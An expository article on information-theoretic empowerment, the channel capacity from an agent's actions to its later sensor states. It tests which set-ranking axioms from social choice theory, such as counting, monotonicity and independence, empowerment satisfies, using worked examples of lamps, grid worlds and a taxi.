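# Which set-ranking axioms does information-theoretic empowerment satisfy?

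## What is empowerment, and in what sense does it rank sets?

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive. An agent here is anything that acts through actuators and perceives through sensors, such as an animal, a robot, or a program that moves about a grid. Empowerment treats the link from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel, in the information-theoretic sense, and is the capacity of that channel in bits. It is zero when the agent's actions don't affect its sensor readings, and it rises with the amount of control that the agent has and can perceive.

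Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a utility function that wouldn't need to be redesigned for each new task, and they noticed that animals and people often seek things that give them more options. Money lets its owner do more things, high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available. They summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

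Following that advice means preferring some sets of options to others. Economists and social choice theorists have studied such preferences for decades by writing down axioms, which are conditions that a sensible ranking of sets might have to meet. Empowerment gives every set of options a number, so it also ranks sets, and we can ask which of these axioms its ranking satisfies. The answer has some practical importance because empowerment is now a candidate measure of power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that without some way to measure power, we cannot recognise an AI system that is amassing it or notice that people are gradually losing theirs. Empowerment is one of the two measures they examine.

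### The channel as a table

At a given moment, an agent has a set of available action sequences of length n, where n is the horizon. Each sequence a leads to each sensor state s after n steps with some probability P_a(s). These probabilities form a table, called the channel, with one row for every sequence and one column for every sensor state. Each row is a probability distribution, and the set of rows is the agent's menu.

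In this definition the agent chooses the entire action sequence in advance and reads the sensor only at the end. Engineers call such a plan "open-loop", whereas a "closed-loop" agent may adjust each action to what it has observed so far. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that this makes matters much simpler, because one can treat each sequence as a single action with no inner structure.

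Suppose an agent in a dark room can either wait or press a lamp switch that works half the time. Its sensor detects only whether the lamp is lit.

| Action | dark | lit |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 1 | 0 |
| press | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The columns, and everything derived from them, depend on the choice of sensor. In a companion paper, also called *Empowerment*, Klyubin and his co-authors ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same row if the sensor registers only the visible page, but different rows if it also registers the feel of the moving hand. They answer according to what the agent itself can perceive. If a neurosurgeon can see that a patient makes a certain neuron fire, but the patient never perceives any effect of it, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Later work often narrows the sensor on purpose.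 In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and only these enter the calculation.

Actions with identical rows count once. Klyubin and colleagues describe them as a single "logical action", so a menu is a set of distributions rather than a list in which an entry could occur twice.

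### From entropy to capacity

The entropy of a random sensor state S, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), measures the uncertainty about S before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.722 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

To speak of the entropy of the later sensor state one needs to know how likely each action is. So assign the actions weights p(a) that sum to one. The sensor state s then has the overall probability q(s) = Σ p(a) P_a(s), and the mutual information between action and sensor state is

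I(A;S) = H(S) − Σ p(a) H(P_a),

the total uncertainty about the sensor state minus the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount that the sensor reading reveals, on average, about which action the agent took.

For the lamp, let w be the weight on pressing, so that the lamp is lit with probability w/2. Waiting leaves no uncertainty and pressing leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is h(w/2) − w, where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. Equal weights, w = 1/2, give 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. A slightly smaller w gives more, because only pressing adds noise. The mutual information peaks where its slope is zero, at w = 2/5, when the lamp is four times as likely to be dark as lit. Its value there is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, or exactly log₂(5/4).

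That maximum is the capacity of the channel. The definition of 2005 is just this, with sequences of n actions as the inputs and the sensor n steps later as the output:

C(A) = max over p of I(A;S).

So the agent with the faulty switch has an empowerment of 0.322 bits. If the switch worked reliably, the rows would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best weights would be equal, and the empowerment would be 1 bit.

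Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising behaviour "a device for scoring the state", so the weights are neither a forecast of what the agent will do nor advice about how often to press. Salge and colleagues likewise stress that empowerment concerns potential influence, meaning that the agent works out what it could do to the world without doing it. Capacity has its strict meaning over many uses of a channel. A person who signalled to a friend with the faulty lamp many times could, with a clever enough code, send reliable yes-or-no answers at an average of a little over three uses each. An agent that acts once has no such guarantee, so for it 0.322 bits is better taken as a score than as an amount of information delivered.

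### Capacity as the radius of a ball

There is a second formula for the same number, and it suits questions about sets much better. It rests on relative entropy. For two distributions P and q over the sensor states,

D(P ‖ q) = Σ P(s) log₂ (P(s)/q(s)).

*Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) describes D as the expected extra description length from using q in place of the true distribution P. It is zero when P and q are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P gives some chance to a state that q excludes. D behaves like a distance in some ways, but it depends on direction. It is 1 bit from waiting to pressing but infinite from pressing to waiting, because waiting rules out a lit lamp and pressing does not.

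The second formula is

C(A) = min over q of max over a in A of D(P_a ‖ q).

The formula chooses the distribution q that makes the distance to the farthest row as small as possible. Kumar and Manolakos (2012), in *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e*, describe the capacity as the radius of the smallest "information ball" that contains all the rows, with the best q at its centre.

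One half of the proof takes two lines. For any weights p and any q,

Σ p(a) D(P_a ‖ q) = I(A;S) + D(p_S ‖ q),

where p_S is the distribution of the sensor state under the weights p. The last term is never negative, and an average never exceeds its largest member, so I(A;S) is at most max D(P_a ‖ q), whatever p and q may be. Hence the capacity cannot exceed the radius.

For the other half, let q\* be the distribution of the sensor state under the best weights. Kumar and Manolakos show for a table with two rows that, as weight moves from one row to the other, the mutual information changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two rows' distances from the current q. At the maximum that rate is zero, so both rows are equally far from q\*, and their common distance is the mutual information, C. The same reasoning applies to more rows, except that some may have no weight. Such a row cannot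 be farther than C from q\*, because putting a little weight on it would then raise the mutual information above its maximum.

We can check this with the lamp, where the best weights give q\* = (4/5, 1/5). Waiting is log₂(5/4) from q\*, and pressing is the same distance away, since ½ log₂(5/8) + ½ log₂(5/2) = ½ log₂(25/16) = log₂(5/4). If we move the centre to (3/4, 1/4), pressing is closer, at 0.208 bits, but waiting is now 0.415 bits away, so the ball must be larger.

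The centre q\* is unique. If all the rows lie within C of some q, then with the best weights, the left side of the identity above is at most C. The right side is C + D(q\* ‖ q), so D(q\* ‖ q) must be zero and q = q\*. The best weights, however, need not be unique. If the room had two identical faulty switches, the agent could divide the weight of 2/5 between them in any way without changing the result. *The Renyi Capacity and Center* (2016) credits Kemperman with the general theorem that capacity equals radius for any set of distributions, and that the centre exists and is unique whenever they are finite.

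The min-max formula is useful for comparing sets because it depends only on the rows, not on the weights. Adding an option to a menu adds a point to a cloud of points, and one can then check whether the smallest ball around the cloud has to grow.

### Menus, reachable sets and states of the world

People who say that empowerment "ranks options" may have any of three things in mind, and axioms apply to them differently.

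The formula ranks menus directly. Menu A ranks at least as high as menu B when C(A) ≥ C(B). The menu with the repaired switch (1 bit) ranks above the menu with the faulty switch (0.322 bits), which ranks above the menu with only waiting (0 bits). At horizons beyond one step, the elements of a menu are sequences of actions. An agent with three buttons has nine sequences of length two, and a fourth button raises that to sixteen, so one new button adds seven sequences. An axiom about adding one option to a set therefore applies to adding a row of the table, and its consequences for adding a button have to be worked out separately.

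The reachable set is the set of sensor states that at least one action in the menu produces with positive probability. When outcomes are certain, empowerment ranks reachable sets, because the capacity depends only on the number of states in the set. With noise, the reachable set alone does not determine empowerment. For example, the agent with the repaired switch and the agent with the faulty one have the same reachable set, dark and lit, but one has about three times the empowerment of the other.

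Most of the applied literature ranks states of the world. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes a "pseudo-utility" that assigns a value to each state and favours highly empowered states. The actuators stay the same from state to state, but the table changes. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put, and a box that occupies one cell. At a horizon of five steps, cells far from the box have an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the agent can push the box and its sensor registers the box's position, empowerment rises towards the box, up to 7.79 bits, because the agent can change the box's position as well as its own. If the box is immovable, it blocks movement, and empowerment falls as the agent approaches, to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box but cannot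 perceive it, every cell has the same 5.93 bits. Whether empowerment favours cells near the box thus depends on the physics of the box and on the sensor, and nobody had to specify either preference by hand.

A state's value is the value of its menu, so the ranking of menus fully determines the ranking of states. There is no operation of "adding an option to a state", so the axioms for sets can be applied to states only after working out which menu each state offers.

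### Axioms, and three ways to read a set

A set ranking is a relation "at least as good as" between sets. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, start from rankings that are weak orders. In a weak order, every set is at least as good as itself, at least one of any two sets is at least as good as the other (completeness), and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). Many natural rules are not weak orders. For example, if one set ranks above another only when it contains the other, then {x} and {y} are unranked relative to each other, which violates completeness. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in the standard survey, *Ranking Sets of Objects*, warn that comparisons of complex sets may be incomplete or intransitive.

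Empowerment ranks menus completely and transitively because it assigns each menu a real number, its capacity. Any other real-valued measure would do the same, so the further axioms a measure satisfies are what distinguish it from others.

A set-ranking axiom is a condition that the relation must satisfy for all sets of a certain form. Some axioms involve only sets. For example, under the weak version of independence that Geist and Endriss use, if A is strictly better than B, then adding the same new element to both must not reverse the order. Other axioms also presuppose a preference over single elements. Under dominance, also known as the Gärdenfors principle, adding an element better than every member of a set makes the set better, and adding one worse than every member makes it worse. Empowerment includes no preference over elements (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that goals are completely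 absent from it), so testing it against dominance requires supplying one.

Whether an axiom is reasonable depends on what it means to "have" a set, and there are three interpretations in the literature. Under complete uncertainty, the agent gets one element and has no say in which. With an opportunity set, the agent chooses one element. In the third interpretation, the agent gets all the elements together. Geist and Endriss give an example in which the ranking of two sets differs under each interpretation. Suppose a person likes both mangoes and apples but prefers mangoes. If chance decides which fruit she gets, {mango} is better than {mango, apple}, because the larger set may yield an apple. If she chooses, and cares only about the fruit she ends up eating, the two sets are equally good. If she gets everything in the set, the larger one is better. Dominance is plausible when chance decides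 but plainly wrong when she gets both fruits.

Barberà and colleagues argue that, if a person prefers x to y, six different rankings of {x}, {y} and {x, y} are defensible, each in a different setting.

| Ranking, best first | A setting in which it makes sense |
|---|---|
| {x}; {x, y}; {y} | chance decides, and the person maximises expected utility |
| {x}; then {x, y} and {y} tied | chance decides, and the person looks only at the worst case |
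| {x} and {x, y} tied; then {y} | the person chooses, and only the final choice matters |
| {x, y}; {x}; {y} | the person chooses and also values the freedom to choose, or receives both and likes both |
| {x}; {y}; {x, y} | the person receives both and dislikes both |
| {x, y}; then {x} and {y} tied | only freedom of choice matters |

Empowerment belongs in the last row. Let x and y be two actions that lead with certainty to two different sensor states. A menu with a single action has capacity zero, because the smallest ball around one point has radius zero. So {x} and {y} tie at 0 bits, however much better x is, while {x, y} has 1 bit. Barberà and colleagues identify this as the only one of the six rankings that does not extend the preference over the elements.

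A menu is an opportunity set because the agent chooses the row. But the survey's opportunity sets usually contain plain outcomes, while a menu contains lotteries. The agent in the dark room chooses between waiting and pressing, and if it presses, chance decides whether the lamp lights. The calculation uses the known odds of the lamp lighting, so this differs from complete uncertainty, where there are no odds to use.

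## Is empowerment just a count of options when outcomes are certain?

When chance plays no part, each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor state. Every row of the table then has a single 1 among zeros, so the entropy H(P_a) is zero for every sequence, and the mutual information reduces to H(S). If the agent can reach k different states, H(S) is largest when all k are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by giving each state the same total weight. The result, which Salge and colleagues derive in this way, is

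C = log₂ k.

The ball formula also gives log₂ k. If the centre q spreads its probability evenly over the k reachable states, every row is log₂ k away from it. Any other q gives some reachable state a probability below 1/k, so the row for an action that leads to that state is more than log₂ k away.

The grid-world values in the previous section are therefore logarithms of whole numbers. On the open grid, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. The lowest value near the immovable box, 5.86 bits, corresponds to 58 cells. For a 10 × 10 maze with the same five actions, Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 cells.

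In all these places the agent has the same 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, so many sequences must end in the same cell. A smaller example is an agent on a line that takes two steps, each to the left or to the right. Its four sequences lead to three positions, because left-right and right-left both return it to the start. If it chose among the four sequences with equal probability, it would end at the start half the time, and H(S) would be 1.5 bits. H(S) is highest, at log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, when each position has probability one third, with left-right and right-left sharing the third for the start. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that in deterministic worlds in general, an agent that picks its actions uniformly will usually visit some end states more often than others, while one that uses the capacity-achieving weights visits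 them all equally often.

When outcomes are certain, a list of the reachable states is enough to calculate empowerment, without searching for the best weights. Salge and colleagues use this to estimate empowerment from a sample of the action sequences, and remark that in deterministic worlds empowerment is basically a measure of mobility. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) take the link between empowerment and the number of reachable states as known and look for its counterpart in noisy and continuous worlds.

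### Three axioms that leave only counting

Economists had arrived at counting in a different way. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) compares opportunity sets by the freedom they offer, whatever the chooser prefers. It proposes three axioms, which Barberà and colleagues state as follows.

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} and {y} rank equally, for any options x and y.
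2. Strict monotonicity, in its simplest case: {x, y} ranks above {x} whenever x and y are different.
3. Independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A is at least as good as B exactly when A ∪ {x} is at least as good as B ∪ {x}.

The theorem is that a transitive relation satisfies all three axioms if and only if it ranks sets by the number of options they contain. Completeness follows from these assumptions, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

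The proof first shows that all sets of the same size tie. Any two single-option sets {a} and {c} tie, and independence keeps them tied as we add the same further options to both, one at a time. So swapping one member of a set for an option outside it never changes the set's rank, and a series of such swaps turns any set into any other set of the same size. Next, {f, g} ranks above {f}, and adding the same further options to both preserves the strict ranking, so an extra option always raises a set's rank. If A has more options than B, some subset of A has as many options as B and therefore ties with it. A ranks above that subset, so A ranks above B.

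Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms one by one to find out which matters most. If the axioms require only that an extra option never lower a set's rank, they also allow the trivial ranking in which all sets tie. If, in addition, independence applies only when options are added and not when they are removed, the axioms allow a family of rankings that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. All of these are still forms of counting. Foster concludes that the first axiom is the key one. Jones and Sugden had introduced it as the "principle of no choice" nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu. Empowerment satisfies it, since every menu with a single row has 0 bits.

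If an agent can bring about each of k distinct outcomes with certainty, its empowerment is log₂ k. This rises with k, so empowerment ranks sets of such outcomes exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. All three axioms hold, because one outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and a new outcome adds one to the count of any set that lacks it.

The axioms determine only the order of the sets. The logarithm comes from information theory, and it starts to matter when someone averages empowerment across states, as Salge and colleagues do when they define an average over the states that an agent may be in. Suppose one agent always has four possible outcomes, while another has one or eight with equal probability. The second agent has more outcomes on average (4.5 against 4) but lower average empowerment (1.5 bits against 2).

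### Outcomes and actions

The agreement with Pattanaik and Xu ends if the options are actions. Let menu A contain two actions that lead to outcomes 1 and 2, and let menu B contain two actions that lead to outcomes 3 and 4. Let x be another action that leads to outcome 1.

| Menu | Outcomes it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 bit |
| B | 3, 4 | 1 bit |
| A with x | 1, 2 | 1 bit |
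| B with x | 1, 3, 4 | 1.585 bits |

Strict monotonicity fails because adding x to A does not increase its empowerment. Independence fails because A and B have equal empowerment without x, but B has more once x is added to both. Even the simplest case of monotonicity fails, because a menu whose only action leads to outcome 1 has 0 bits of empowerment both before and after x is added.

Whether these are real violations depends on what counts as an element of a menu. If the elements are rows of the table, x is not new, because an action already in A has the same row, so the axioms don't apply to adding it. If the elements are actions distinguished by name, x is new and both axioms fail. Deterministic empowerment therefore satisfies the Pattanaik-Xu axioms when menus are sets of outcomes, but not when they are sets of actions.

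Duplicate actions are common. In the maze, an agent that steps into a wall stays where it is, which has the same effect as waiting. The agent has 3,125 sequences in every cell, so a count of sequences would rank all cells equally. The differences between 11 and 46 reachable cells arise only because some cells produce more duplicates than others. Some measures of freedom do count actions, including Steiner's index, which Barberà and colleagues describe as the share of a given list of actions that a person is free to perform. If the list has separate entries for pressing a lamp's switch with the left hand and with the right, a person who gains the use of a second hand becomes freer by this index, even though either hand has the same effect on the lamp.

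Empowerment also violates a milder axiom when several actions have the same outcome. Barberà and colleagues report Puppe's proposal that every set should contain at least one "essential" option, meaning one whose removal would lower the set's rank. Under simple counting, every option is essential. Suppose, however, that a person can switch a lamp on or off, each with either hand. These four actions have an empowerment of 1 bit, and removing any one of them leaves it at 1 bit, so none is essential. Removing both ways of switching the lamp on, though, would leave only one possible outcome.

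### Why uniform weights give a different answer

Duplicate actions don't change capacity, because capacity is maximised over the weights on the actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, illustrate this with an agent that has 100 actions. In one state, all 100 have the same effect. In another, 99 share one effect and the hundredth has a different one. An obvious measure that takes less computation is the mutual information with equal weights on all the actions. Jung and colleagues give their values in nats, which use the natural logarithm, so 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

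Both measures are zero in the first state. In the second, equal weights give only 0.056 nats, because the agent would take the hundredth action just 1% of the time and its sensor state would be almost certain in advance. Capacity is reached when the hundredth action gets half the weight and the other 99 share the rest. This gives 0.69 nats, the same as for an agent with only two actions that have different effects.

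With equal weights, adding an action can even lower the score. An agent with two different actions scores 0.69 nats, but if it gains 98 copies of one of them, its score falls to 0.056. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) describes the same effect in the entropy indices that biologists use to measure diversity. If a population is evenly split between two species, adding many individuals of one species lowers the index, though no species has disappeared.

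Longer horizons make the problem worse, because the number of sequences grows quickly. Jung and colleagues also consider a world with three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can't leave. They convert the information into an effective number of choices by taking its exponential. From one of the other states, capacity gives two choices at every horizon from one to five steps. Weighting all sequences equally gives 2 choices at one step, 1.75 at two and only 1.14 at five. One would expect these values if a single sequence of each length avoided the trap, so that 31 of the 32 five-step sequences had the same result.

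Ji and colleagues call the capacity "potential empowerment" and the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves "effective empowerment". Effective empowerment is much lower than potential empowerment for an agent that picks at random among its 100 actions. The capacity is the better measure of what an agent could do. Mutual information has its own axioms as a measure of freedom, which a later section covers.

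### The red car, the blue car and the train

Counting outcomes handles exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. In an example from Bervoets and Gravel, a traveller who can reach a destination only by blue car may well be exactly as unfree as one who can reach it only by train, but it doesn't follow that a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a red car.

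It does follow if we accept independence. As in the first step of the proof above, the sets {blue car} and {train} tie because neither offers a choice, and adding a red car to both must leave them tied. Anyone who keeps the principle of no choice but thinks that the train adds more than a second car has to give up independence. Bervoets and Gravel trace the thought to Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is worth more than a stone but denied that two angels must therefore be worth more than one angel and one stone.

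Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule to deal with similarity between options. As Bervoets and Gravel describe it, one decides whether each pair of options is similar, divides each set into as few groups of similar options as possible, and counts the groups. Deterministic empowerment is a case of this rule, although it violates Pattanaik and Xu's 1990 axioms when the options are actions. If two actions are "similar" when they lead to the same sensor state, the groups are the sets of duplicate actions, and their number is k.

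Empowerment also shares that rule's main weakness, which is that two options are either similar or not. Bervoets and Gravel want degrees of dissimilarity, and they characterise a ranking that judges a set by its two most dissimilar members. In their example, the options are travelling by bike, by car, by train or on foot. Walking and the train are the most dissimilar pair, and walking and cycling are the least. Their ranking places {foot, train} above {bike, foot}, whereas empowerment gives both 1 bit. But their ranking also makes {foot, train} only as diverse as all four options, which they concede is counterintuitive, while empowerment gives the four 2 bits and the pair 1 bit. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares sets by the range their options span, then considers how to settle conflicts between the range and the number of options.

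With noise, two actions can count as more than one option and fewer than two. The faulty lamp switch had a capacity of log₂(5/4) bits, equivalent to one and a quarter perfectly distinct outcomes. But noise doesn't supply the missing degrees, because capacity depends on how easily one action's result can be mistaken for another's. That has little to do with how similar the results are in ways that matter to a traveller. A red car and a blue car are hard to confuse in daylight, so they count as two full options.

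### What the sensor can tell apart

Empowerment can also meet the objection about the car and the train if we change the sensor. If the traveller's sensor registers only the type of vehicle, the red and blue cars lead to the same sensor state, so the choice between them is worth 0 bits, while the choice between a car and a train is worth 1 bit. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism".

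Coarsening a sensor, which means merging some of its states into one, can never raise empowerment. If outcomes are certain, this is because merging states can't increase their number. It is also true with noise. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that a channel whose output has been "garbled", whether by merging outputs or by making them less reliable, is always less capable than the original. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) defines "less capable" to mean that the channel's mutual information is no larger than the original's for any weights on the inputs. Capacity is the largest mutual information over all weights, so it can't be larger either.

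A less detailed sensor never raises a state's empowerment, but it can change how states rank. Suppose a traveller can choose between a red, a blue and a green car in one town, and between a red car and a train in another. If the sensor registers both colour and type, empowerment is 1.585 bits in the first town and 1 bit in the second. If it registers only type, the first town drops to 0 bits and the second stays at 1. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore switch its preference from the first town to the second when the sensor stops registering colour.

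Empowerment can't rank the maze cells when the sensor is too fine. If the agent's sensor also records every action it has taken, all 3,125 sequences lead to different sensor states, so every cell ties at log₂ 3,125 = 11.61 bits. The cells also tie if the sensor has only one state, which gives each of them 0 bits. Empowerment can distinguish a cell in the open from one in a dead end only with a sensor between these extremes.

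In continuous worlds, empowerment is at the first of these extremes by default. Jung and colleagues note that it always takes its maximum value if the dynamics are deterministic and each action leads to a different point. They therefore add a little random noise to the simulation, which they suggest can be thought of as the limited resolution of the agent's actuators or sensors. The economists' rule has a similar difficulty with infinite sets, where counting no longer gives a simple index of the quantity of options. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later studied sets of points in space, where ranking by volume is one way to meet their requirements.

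An animal's sensors are part of its body, so nobody had to choose which outcomes count as distinct for it. An engineer building a robot, or a researcher measuring a person's power, has to choose which features of the future to include. That choice involves a judgement about similarity, even though the formula for capacity has no term for it.

### Counting as what remains

Pattanaik and Xu called the counting principle "naive", and Barberà and colleagues say that many others agree. Foster defends it by reading the theorem as a description of what is left when we know almost nothing about the options. If we can't tell one option from another in any way that matters, the only rankings that satisfy his weakened axioms are counting, counting up to a ceiling and treating all sets as equal. Counting leaves out other aspects of freedom, but Foster thinks this objection has little force if we have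 no information about them. He notes that counting can also be derived from a model with preferences. Arrow's measure averages the best attainable utility over the tastes a person may turn out to have, and it can reduce to counting if every possible ordering of the options is equally likely.

Foster accepts the defence only where information is that scarce. Once we know what the agent prefers, he argues, supporters of counting must explain why we should disregard those preferences. The inventors of empowerment could answer that they designed it for use before anyone has specified a task, when there are no preferences to consult. This answer doesn't work as well for similarity, because a robot that senses its position usually has coordinates, which can be used to calculate distances. Yet its empowerment is 1 bit whether it can reach two neighbouring cells or two cells at opposite ends of the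 maze.

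## Does having more options always mean more empowerment?

Counting options assumes that people get what they choose. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert's observation that Pattanaik and Xu's setting has no uncertainty, so an undesirable option can't come about by accident. When outcomes are uncertain, "more options" can mean more available actions or more possible sensor states. If each action is certain to produce its own state, more actions means more possible states. With noise, one can increase without the other. Adding actions to a menu never reduces empowerment, but an agent that can reach more states may have less empowerment.

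### Adding an action to the menu

If an agent with menu A gains a new action b, it can still use every old weighting by giving b a weight of zero. The maximum mutual information therefore can't fall, so C(A ∪ {b}) ≥ C(A). This property, called weak monotonicity, holds for every table. It also holds at longer horizons, since all the old action sequences remain available.

Foster thinks few people would dispute weak monotonicity as a condition on freedom, while the strict version is more doubtful because it requires every new option to increase freedom, whatever the option is like. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, observe that all the rules in the literature on freedom of choice satisfy one version or the other.

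Whether weak monotonicity holds depends on who chooses. Foster points out that if nature picks an element at random, adding one of below-average utility makes a set worse, and if an enemy picks, adding an element can never make the set better. Empowerment avoids both problems because the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions. This argument also requires that adding an action doesn't change the outcome probabilities of the existing ones, and it leaves out the effort of choosing from a longer list.

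Strict monotonicity fails, even if we ignore duplicate actions. An agent that can wait or press a reliable lamp switch has 1 bit of empowerment. Adding the faulty switch from the first section, which lights the lamp half the time, leaves this unchanged, because the agent could already get the same result by tossing a coin to decide whether to press the reliable switch. The faulty switch added 0.322 bits for an agent that could otherwise only wait, so how much an option adds depends on which other options are available.

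### A test for useful options

The ball formula gives an exact test. If q\* is the centre of the smallest ball around A's rows, then

C(A ∪ {b}) > C(A) if and only if D(P_b ‖ q\*) > C(A).

In other words, a new action helps exactly when its row lies outside the old ball.

To prove this, suppose first that the new row lies inside the ball or on its surface. The ball then contains all the rows of the larger menu, so the capacity can't exceed C(A), and by weak monotonicity it can't be lower. Now suppose that the new row lies outside the ball but the capacity stays the same. Some ball of radius C(A) then contains all the rows of the larger menu, including those of A. But the only ball of that radius containing all the rows of A is the one centred on q\*, which doesn't contain the new row. This is a contradiction, so the capacity must rise.

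For the agent that can wait or press the faulty switch, q\* is (4/5, 1/5) and the radius is 0.322 bits. A second switch that works a quarter of the time is 0.011 bits from the centre, which is less than the radius, so adding it doesn't change the agent's empowerment. A switch that works three quarters of the time is 1.011 bits away, which is more than the radius, and adding it raises empowerment to 0.558 bits. The agent could then discard the original faulty switch without losing any empowerment, because pressing the better switch two times in three also lights the lamp half the time.

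The test also shows that adding an action raises empowerment if the action has any chance of reaching a state that no other action reaches. The old centre q\* gives such a state zero probability, so the new row is infinitely far from it. But the gain can be tiny. If the agent can either wait, which has a certain outcome, or press a switch that works once in a hundred times, its empowerment is 0.0053 bits. When the chance of success r is very small, empowerment is roughly 0.53r bits.

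There is an upper limit on the gain too, which is easiest to state with the effective number of options, N = 2^C(A). One new action raises N by at most 1. To see this, place a new centre between the old one and the new row, at

q = (N q\* + P_b)/(N + 1).

This q gives every state at least N/(N + 1) times the probability that q\* gives it, so each old row is at most log₂ N + log₂((N + 1)/N) = log₂(N + 1) from q. The new row is also at most log₂(N + 1) from q, so a ball of that radius contains every row. Adding an action gains the full 1 if its possible outcomes don't overlap with those of any other action. Adding the faulty switch to waiting gained a quarter, and adding the switch that works one time in a hundred gained 0.0037.

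A simulated taxi illustrates the test in a noisy environment. Jung and colleagues calculate three-step empowerment for a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where a passenger waits at one of four marked locations. The taxi can move in four directions, with a 20% chance of moving at random instead, and it can also try to pick up or drop off the passenger. Trying to pick up does nothing unless the taxi is at the passenger's location. Empowerment rises at that location and at cells two steps away, from which the taxi can still reach the passenger and pick them up within three steps. Only sequences with a pick-up can put the passenger in the car, so by the test, having sequences that do so must raise the taxi's empowerment.

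### Options with uncertain results

Some economists reject monotonicity for uncertain options. Gekker and Piggins, in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, argue that adding an option may not improve a set if the agent is unsure what the option is worth. Their axioms lead to a rule that ranks sets only by how many uncertain options they contain, with fewer being better. Arlegi and Dimitrov divide options into known and unknown ones, depending on whether the agent has the information needed to evaluate them, and characterise several rules. One counts only the known options, and another subtracts the number of unknown options from the number of known ones. They have in mind a shopper who wants some choice but is annoyed by a shelf full of unfamiliar brands.

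Suppose an agent has two reliable actions, which lead to states 1 and 2, and gains a third that leads to one of states 1 to 4 with equal probability. If we treat the random action as unknown, the subtracting rule lowers the agent's score from 2 to 1, and the rule that counts known options leaves it at 2. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1 + log₂(17/16) = 1.087 bits, or from 2 effective options to 2.125. The agent reaches this maximum by choosing the random action with probability 2/17 and splitting the rest equally between the reliable ones.

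The comparison is loose, because the lottery's odds are known, unlike those of an unfamiliar brand. The capacity calculation assumes that the agent knows every entry in the table. An agent that had to guess the odds would have a reason to dislike unknown options, and the formula doesn't account for that reason.

### When one menu can imitate another

The faulty switch added nothing because the agent could imitate it by randomising between two other actions. Nasser (2017) studies this relation in general in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*. One channel is "input-degraded" from another if it can be reproduced by randomising over the other's inputs. For menus, B is input-degraded from A if every row of B is a weighted average of rows of A. In Nasser's geometric version of the condition, the convex hull of A's rows (the smallest convex shape containing them)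 must also contain B's rows.

Two menus can imitate each other if and only if their hulls have the same corners. With only two sensor states, the hull is a line segment with at most two corners. So if an agent's actions affect whether a lamp is lit, only the actions most and least likely to leave it lit matter, however many others the agent has.

If menu A can imitate menu B, A's empowerment is at least as high as B's. The distance from a centre to an average of rows is never more than the average of their distances, so any ball that contains A's rows also contains their convex hull, where B's rows lie. Nasser concludes that menus that can imitate each other have equal capacity, using Claude Shannon's result that if a code works for one channel, an equally good code exists for any channel that can imitate it.

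Nasser also relates imitation to an agent's goals, using a game in which a player sees a symbol, chooses an input, and receives a payoff that depends on both the symbol and the channel's random output. The symbol can stand for the player's current goal. He proves that A can imitate B if and only if A's best average payoff is at least as high as B's in every such game. An agent can therefore discard any action that it can imitate with the others, whatever its goals are.

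Adding an action can also leave empowerment unchanged even when no mixture of the existing actions can imitate it. For example, a robot has three commands, which send it to the kitchen, the hall and the garage. Each works 80% of the time and has a 10% chance of sending the robot to each of the other two rooms. The robot's empowerment is 0.663 bits, and the centre of the ball gives each room a probability of one third. A new command sends the robot to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, and never to the garage. Its row is 0.585 bits from the centre, inside the ball, so it doesn't increase empowerment. But every old command, and every random mixture of them, carries at least a 10% risk of the garage. An owner who wants above all to keep the robot out of the garage therefore has good reason to want the new command.

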